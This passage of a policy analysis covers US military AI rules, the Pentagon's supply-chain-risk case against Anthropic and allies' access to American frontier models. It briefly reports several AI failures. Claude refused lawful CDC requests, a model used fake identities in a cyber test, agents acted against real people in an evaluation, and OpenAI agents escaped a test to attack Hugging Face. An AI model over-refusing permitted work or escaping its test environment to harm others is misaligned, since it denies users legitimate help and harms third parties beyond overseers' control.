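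In NSPM-11, the president gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version. In June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth of the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Others worry that the wording will stay vague. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

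### Who should set the limits

Supporters of "any lawful use" terms argue that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president or members of Congress but not the head of an AI company. Armies buy missiles and aircraft without asking the manufacturers to approve each mission, and a manufacturer rarely knows enough about a mission to judge it. A commander also has to know beforehand whether a tool will work, and a filter added by the developer during a war could stop it from working. The power to add one would give the company's managers an unauthorized say in military operations, and a later owner could use that power for worse reasons than the present one.

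According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department also says that the operator and the chain of command, not "the software itself", are responsible for using AI lawfully. This gives investigators someone to hold to account. But the same statement says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is misleading if it means a person approves each target, because the directive allows weapons that select their own targets.

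Developers can answer that they know better than the customer where their models fail. A company that says its model is not reliable enough to choose targets is giving a technical warning as well as a moral opinion. An aircraft maker would similarly refuse to certify a plane for speeds at which it might break up. The law also reflects what was possible when Congress wrote it. Following the law is a weaker safeguard if nobody has yet considered mass profiling from purchased data, and courts may never consider it if the programme is secret and no one can prove that the government watched them.

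The argument from elections is a strong reason for Congress to decide, but a weaker one for letting the department decide alone, because the department wrote the directive, grants the waivers and is the first to interpret "lawful". Fixed limits in a statute would also address much of the commander's concern, because they would not change when a developer updated its filters. Until Congress passes such limits, a negotiated clause such as OpenAI's on purchased data is a reasonable stopgap, because the department agreed to it and the public can read it.

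### What Congress has required and proposed

So far Congress has mostly asked for information, through the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Since the 2024 bill, the department has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 bill added yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Under the 2026 bill, the department must also tell the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, and say why, for which weapon and for how long. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department need not tell the committees if it later extends the waiver.

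The 2026 bill also requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses, but not until June 2027. The department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. A targeting tool used by 50 specialists would not count as major, although it could be far more dangerous than a writing assistant used by thousands.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for 2027, which it finished in June. The draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record how they selected targets. The department would track failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It leaves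 out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. It would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the department wants to cut by two-thirds.

The draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This could cover the million-phone example even if the purchase was legal. The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills, so their effect would depend largely on how the department interpreted them.

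The House committee's draft was less strict, giving the department a year to rewrite its own policy. The new policy would apply to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would therefore cover the cloud model that picks 200 targets for an officer, which a rule about weapons alone can miss. The department would also have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. In another section, the committee told the department to bring new AI models into service faster.

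Neither draft is law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December and the House released a version the same day, but differences remained (Aviation Week, 2026, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*). The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for that work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress adopts the House committee's timetable, the department will have until about the end of 2027 to write rules for weapons that the new command may already be using.

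## The supply-chain-risk case against Anthropic

Congress had set few limits on military AI when the Department of War and Anthropic began arguing over Anthropic's usage restrictions in the autumn of 2025. The department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, one of its AI platforms, and told Anthropic to replace the restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. It relied on two statutes. Anthropic sued under both, and the courts reached opposite results.

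### From negotiation to removal

The department had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for the department banned the two disputed uses throughout.

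From December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that a user could collect more information about Americans than intended. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred. In February a Pentagon spokesman said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could forbid these uses.

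Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 pm on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

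At 3:47 pm the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which, read literally, meant that even a caterer at an army base had to cancel its Claude subscription.

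Michael wrote a four-page memorandum explaining the risk afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Claude from all systems within 180 days, by early September. Lin dates this order to 5 March, while the appeals court dates it to 6 March.

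### Two statutes and two courts

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which dates from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that run weapons or carry intelligence. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. A company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in California.

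| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding functions to it or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating it |
| Court | Judge Lin, Northern District of California | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Evidence | No basis for expecting sabotage | "Ample support" for a risk |
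| Notice | The department had to warn Anthropic first | Any error did no harm |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August | Exclusion upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A supplier can therefore be a risk under one law but not the other. The rulings on notice and free speech are harder to reconcile.

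### The California ruling

Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts and hacks. The Senate committee behind the law had worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A supplier that openly insists on a contract term does none of this. If such insistence were enough, Lin reasoned, the Secretary could apply the label to almost anyone he found difficult.

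Lin also found the evidence thin. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that once the department has deployed a model, the company cannot access it, shut it down or see the prompts. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, and has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud providers test before use. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued in court instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing and that the department decides when to install a new model.

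The government's remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, based partly on three incidents. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic did not try to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to it.

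The proposed phone call is the department's best example, since no commander wants to ask a company for permission during an operation. The department had good reason to reject Anthropic's contract over it, but the call is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model it had already delivered.

Other dealings with Anthropic also weakened the government's case. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company either as essential to national security or as a likely saboteur, and Lin thought it could hardly be both. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA, which is part of the department, had begun to deploy it.

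Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

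Lin held separately that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit held that officials must normally show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before applying such a label. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's mistake about remote access if asked.

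On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had complained in his post of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum among the reasons its risk had grown. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the two bans had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

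Lin's ruling covered the president's order and Hegseth's boycott as well as the designation. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some agencies won because they had taken no final action against the company. Lin issued a permanent injunction but left the department free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

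### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had leaned towards the government from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson joined that order, but at the hearing in May she called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

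In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. The majority accepted much the same evidence that Lin had rejected. It reasoned that Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" was not decisive, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The department could decline new versions, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point, since the product goes out of date within months, but it applies equally to every other developer that trains its own models.

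The majority also said the department did not have to look for narrower measures. Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of spending time and money checking every use of Claude by every main contractor.

The judges held that any error in giving Anthropic notice was harmless. The department sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his mind. The majority reasoned that because the company's arguments failed then, it could not show that making them sooner would have helped. But an official may be easier to persuade before he has publicly announced a final decision. The majority also accepted that the department needed to act quickly. The fact that the United States was at war supports this, but the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and was still sending Anthropic contract drafts the day after the designation.

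The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The order of events gives each court some support. Hegseth set his deadline two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which suggests the department would have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had said nothing in public. But the contract dispute does not explain why the president also barred Claude from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth told contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Public criticism explains those measures better. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 act, while Lin was reviewing all of the measures.

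### What "manipulate" means

The judges in Washington disagreed over the word "manipulate" in Section 4713, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a supplier can meet the definition without a bad motive. The majority allowed that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

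Henderson interpreted "otherwise manipulate" by looking at the words around it. Sabotage and malicious functions are hostile acts, so in her view the phrase covers other acts of that kind. She also looked at the law's history and concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, Anthropic did not fit the definition because it had been "honest and upfront" about its restrictions. The Clearinghouse's summary mistakenly reports that she thought Anthropic did fit it.

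Suppose two companies sell mapping software to the department. The first company's contract forbids using the software to track Americans, and the company's managers say they will enforce the ban. The second company allows every use but hides code in the software that blanks the map whenever an operator opens a certain region.

| | Openly refuses one use | Secretly disables the product |
|---|---|---|
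| Section 3252, as Lin reads it | Not a risk | A risk, if the company counts as an adversary |
| Section 4713, majority | Can be a risk | A risk |
| Section 4713, Henderson | Not a risk | A risk |

Everyone would let the department exclude the second company. The department would learn of the hidden code only when the map failed, perhaps during an operation, so it needs the power to act on suspicion before then. It already knows what the first company will not allow, so it can negotiate, buy from a competitor or plan around the restriction.

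A harder case is a company that announces that its next version will refuse to track Americans. The restriction would be in the software itself, and it might also block lawful work that looks similar, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If the software stops working, the effect on an officer using it is the same whatever the supplier's motives. The majority would let the department exclude this company, but Henderson would not, because the department could test the new version and refuse to install it.

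The government also argued in California that open refusal is a warning sign, because a supplier that cannot get its way in negotiations may resort to sabotage. That could be true of a particular company, but officials would need some evidence beyond the refusal, and Lin found none in Anthropic's case.

The wording of the 2018 act partly supports the majority. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and it wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But the majority's definitions cover nearly every software company, because developers control how their products work and restrict their use, for example by limiting a licence to 50 users. The Secretary must still find a national-security risk and consider less intrusive measures, but the majority let him satisfy the second requirement fairly easily. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing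 En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. Henderson's reading better fits a law written to guard against hidden dangers. The majority identified a real problem for commanders, but the department can usually solve it by buying something else.

### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either before the same three judges or the full court. The company argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also objects that he skipped the notice Congress required. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request,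 according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion stands until it acts. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the broad definition also make it plausible that the full court will take this one.

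In California, the government appealed in April against a preliminary injunction that Lin had issued on 26 March. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when Lin issued her final decision in August. The government would need a separate appeal to overturn that decision. WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, expects both cases to take years.

### What contractors can still do

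Without Lin's ruling, Hegseth's boycott would have forced every military contractor to choose between the department and Anthropic. Civilian agencies can also use Claude again, because Lin barred the agencies she found at fault from carrying out the president's order. But the D.C. Circuit left Claude excluded from the department's own supply chain, including contractors' work for the department.

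A company might maintain a logistics system for the navy and also sell booking software to airlines. It can keep using Claude for the airline software but has to keep Claude out of the navy system. Whether its engineers may use Claude to write code that they then copy into the navy system is less clear. The Justice Department told Lin's court that they could under section 3252, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In that case, Claude would be a general tool and Anthropic would not be a formal subcontractor. But those assurances concerned the designation that Lin has since set aside, so a cautious contractor would want the same answer in writing for section 4713.

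The government's lawyers added that the department could tell contractors not to use Claude even as a tool, without relying on the designation. This weakens one of the department's better arguments for the exclusion, that declining to buy from Anthropic is not enough because Claude can still arrive inside a contractor's product. If the department can forbid this through ordinary instructions to contractors, it has less need to call Anthropic a security threat.

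Before Lin's first injunction, the measures had already affected companies outside defence. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. The company produced these figures for a lawsuit, and the injunction prevented most of the losses. Trade associations told Lin that some of their members had no guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

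### What developers can refuse

A developer can still turn down a government contract. The risk arises when it already supplies the department, directly or through a contractor, and wants to keep a restriction the department has decided to remove. Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the department could simply stop buying, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Under the September ruling, the department can also exclude the developer from other companies' military work and publicly call it a security risk.

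Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's definition could also cover OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says it can still change its filters, whereas Claude Gov's monitoring system could not intervene and did not report to Anthropic. If controlling a product and declining some uses amounts to manipulation, OpenAI's arrangement fits at least as well as Anthropic's. OpenAI is safe for now because the department accepted its terms, but a later Secretary could find the same terms too restrictive.

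Developers may therefore settle their limits before the first sale, when they have the least to lose by walking away. The department used one executive's questions about a military operation as evidence against Anthropic, so engineers at other companies whose models are already in the department's systems may hesitate to ask how an operator is using their model, even if they suspect it is making mistakes.

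## Governments that rely on another country's developers

The Department of War can replace Claude with another American model, but most governments have no leading developer at home. Their access to frontier models depends on a foreign company and that company's government. Japan's finance ministry, for example, can use a restricted model only if Anthropic or OpenAI accepts it as a user and the US government does not object. Japan can negotiate with the company and the US government, but it has no power to overrule them.

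*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes developers setting different terms for different users while governments try to regain some control. The US government has much more leverage than its allies because it can order a developer on its own soil to stop.

### What such a government can arrange

| Arrangement | What it provides | What is binding | Who can end it |
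|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with a developer | Cooperation, sometimes early access | Usually nothing | The developer, or Washington by putting pressure on it |
| National testing institute | An independent view of a model's dangers | Only the country's own laws and budget | The developer or Washington can stop the supply of unreleased models |
| Restricted-access programme | Use of the model to find and repair flaws | The developer's rules for users | The developer, or Washington through export controls |
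| Hosting on home soil | Data stored under local law | The hosting contract and local law | The developer, the cloud provider or Washington |
| Intelligence sharing with Washington | Warnings and secret assessments | Rules on protecting secrets | Washington |

Hosting a model domestically protects a government's data better than its access. A ministry that runs Claude in a Frankfurt data centre still needs the developer's permission and usually its updates. The June export order applied worldwide, so hosting in Germany would not have avoided it. The ministry's access would be safer if it held the weights on its own machines, because nobody could switch the model off from abroad. But sending weights to another country is the clearest case of an export, so the US government could block the transfer.

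Intelligence sharing depends even more on goodwill. In March 2025, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while Ukraine was at war. An American warning about a flaw is also less useful to an ally than access to the model that found it, because the ally cannot use a warning to search the rest of its network for other flaws.

### Britain's memoranda

Britain is better placed than most countries that rely on foreign developers. It has a well-funded testing institute and close intelligence ties with Washington, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda with three developers, each with more specific terms on testing than the last.

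In February, the UK and Anthropic agreed to "continue their research collaboration" through AISI in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in July, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. In December, Google DeepMind went further and agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which lasts 36 months.

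All three are voluntary and not legally binding. None of them specifies how long before release AISI should get a model, or what happens if the US government objects. They also don't define "priority", so AISI could always come after American agencies and still have priority over everyone else. Even for the London-based laboratory, the other party to the memorandum is an American company, Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

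The memoranda also encourage Britain to use more American AI. Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and OpenAI may help build British data centres. Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. The assistant will start by helping people find work. These services may well be useful, but if the American government cut off access to the model behind one of them, officials would have to find a replacement quickly.

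### The American request to test first

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK's AISI. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not explain the decision or connect it with AISI's July finding that Mythos 5 had used fake identities in a cyber test. METR (2026), an American research group, had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 before release, but it was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, not its cyber skills.

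A likelier explanation emerged on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The White House did not reply to either outlet, and both developers declined to comment. But an unnamed senior official told Politico that US policy was to test every new frontier model first "because they're American companies".

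The official also said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. This fits events better than a wish to test the models first, because Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and AISI was still waiting more than three weeks later. Unlike a delay for testing, a delay for this purpose could last as long as officials liked, because no network is ever completely secure.

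On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. American developers could again give AISI unreleased models without angering the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's account, which credits the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says that AISI also regained access to Google DeepMind's models.

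Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while the other accounts describe a request. After June, Anthropic had little reason to treat a request differently from an order. All three memoranda were in effect throughout the dispute, but none gave Britain a right it could enforce. Britain regained access because a minister persuaded Washington, and a later administration, or this one if it became less cooperative, could ask the companies to stop sharing again.

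Other countries also rely on AISI's access. In May, Australia and Britain agreed to share information on AI capabilities and how to test them, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026). Australia was then still setting up its own institute. If AISI cannot test an American model, it can share less about that model with Australia.

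### How Japan and the European Union got Mythos

Japan got access quickly by going through the US Treasury. On 12 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Japan's three largest banks in Tokyo, and the American side said it would "positively consider" giving them access to Mythos (Jiji Press, *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). The same day, Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, of plans to give the Japanese government and companies access within two weeks (Jiji Press, *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*, 2026). On 2 June, Katayama announced that the government and several financial institutions were among the 150 or so new users (Jiji Press, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, 2026).

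Japan's finance minister heard about her country's access from an American cabinet member, even though Project Glasswing was a private company's programme. At the time, President Trump had not yet signed the order that gave officials a role in choosing trusted partners.

The European Union took longer. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks and governments use every day. No European institution could see those findings, according to The Next Web. In May, OpenAI was offering the European Commission a new model that could also find software flaws, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. This gave the Commission a second supplier, but one that is subject to the same government as the first.

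Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

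They were still negotiating when the June export controls arrived. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos only in September, three months after the offer and without the new version 5.1 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Washington and the EU's reasonable wish to protect its own systems both contributed to the delay.

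Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a three-month wait uses up 43% to 75% of that time.

Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, six days before the company announced Mythos Preview. The memorandum, like the British texts, sets out a "shared understanding and intent" (Australian Government, 2026). US officials objected to a South Korean telecommunications company getting Mythos. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that people still dispute whether this episode triggered the June export controls.

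### The June suspension abroad

The June order reached Anthropic at 10:21 pm on Friday London time, which was Saturday morning in Tokyo. Foreign governments had no chance to prepare or object before the models went offline.

American customers also lost access to the models, but some got Mythos 5 back before foreign customers did. When Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its international partners. A bank in Osaka that was due to receive Mythos 5 therefore had to use Fable 5 instead, whose safeguards block much security work. A competitor in New York might already be using Mythos 5 to search its own systems for flaws.

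Tech Policy Press reported that foreign governments were alarmed about relying on American AI if Washington could revoke access case by case. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Foreign applicants now needed approval from US officials who did not have to explain their decisions.

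### Should American agencies go first?

The United States has a reasonable case for limiting early access to new models. Its agencies can use a new model to find flaws in American networks before news of those flaws spreads. Some of the repairs also protect allies, because much of the world runs American software. Limiting access also reduces the risk of leaks. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. However, Irving was describing weak security at the companies, and a tester who uses a model over the internet is a much smaller risk because they do not hold its weights.

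Officials could also point to the routine AISI evaluation in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. They could fairly ask a foreign institute to show that its test environment is secure. But OpenAI's agents also escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, so these incidents are a reason for stricter rules on testers in every country.

The allies' best argument is that their hospitals and banks run the same flawed software as America's, and attackers will not wait for America to fix its own systems first. The allies may also doubt that Washington will tell them everything. If the NSA finds a flaw in software that a European power company uses, it may want to keep the flaw secret to exploit elsewhere.

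Excluding AISI is also bad for Americans, because AISI has found weaknesses in American models that their developers then fixed. It can also test at the same time as CAISI, as it did with Kimi K3. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, the two governments agreed to advance the institutes' partnership and exchange staff. If the US government still wants access first, a fixed head start of perhaps ten days would meet most of its security concerns and let allies know when they will get access.

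### National models

A country could avoid the problem by training its own frontier model, but few have come close. Switzerland's federal universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training this version took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a sixteenth of the American threshold.

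Other governments have larger plans. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That August South Korea chose five teams to build national models, with the goal of reaching 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Most such projects use chips from Nvidia, an American company, so the US government keeps some control over them. But a ban on chip exports would slow a country's work on its next model, while the June order immediately shut down models already in use.

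A national model that lags behind the leading models is more useful as a backup for everyday public services than as a replacement for Mythos. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a national model a year behind could manage tasks only about a sixth as long as the leading models could. This would be a serious handicap in searching a power grid for flaws before an attacker finds them, but would hardly matter for summarising letters to a tax office.

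Governments also use the word "sovereign" loosely. Britain's memorandum with OpenAI describes the partnership as supporting "sovereign AI in the UK". The data centres and many of the jobs may be British, but a US government order could still cut off Britain's access to OpenAI's models.

### Open-weight models, including Chinese ones

Open-weight models are the quickest way to reduce this dependence, because a government can download one today and nobody can take it back. They also fall outside the American review of new models. At the doubling rate above, a model four to seven months behind the leaders can complete tasks between a third and a little over half as long as they can.

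The best open-weight models are Chinese. A government that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers need not send data to China, but it cannot fully check the weights for hidden behaviour. It also has no guarantee that the developer, Moonshot, will publish the next version. If Moonshot or Beijing decided against it, the government would be left with a model that fell further behind newer ones.

An ally that uses a Chinese model also has to consider how Washington would react. American officials objected to one South Korean company's access because they suspected the company of ties to China, so they might well object to access for a ministry that has a Chinese model on its network. A government could reduce that risk by keeping the Chinese model away from secret work, or by choosing a weaker open-weight model from a friendlier country.

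### Buying together and bargaining

Several governments could buy access together, as EU members did with Covid vaccines. A large joint contract might win them a notice period before the developer withdraws a model, a promise to keep older versions running, or a place in the first group of users. It would also stop a developer from playing small countries off against each other. But the developer would still have to obey an American export order, whatever the contract said.

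Bargaining with Washington itself is harder. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI data centres use. If either country withheld these supplies, it would hurt American developers, but it would also hurt its own exporters and invite retaliation. Withholding them would also take months to have much effect, so it is a poor response to a sudden shutdown.

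Governments can offer data to developers. In its memorandum with Google DeepMind, for example, Britain agreed to help identify useful datasets in fields such as fusion energy. A government can refuse to share such data in future, but it has little left to bargain with once it has handed over a copy.

Access to customers is more promising. The EU can already restrict a model under its AI Act, though this would punish the developer and European users for a decision made in Washington. Allies could instead use America's wish to sell. In their technology agreement, America and Britain promise to promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models". A country deciding whether to buy that stack could first ask Washington for a written promise of access on the same terms as American users, a minimum notice period and an official it can appeal to. American companies would have good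 reason to support the request, because their foreign customers remember what happened in June.

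## Dependence on private developers and ways to reduce it

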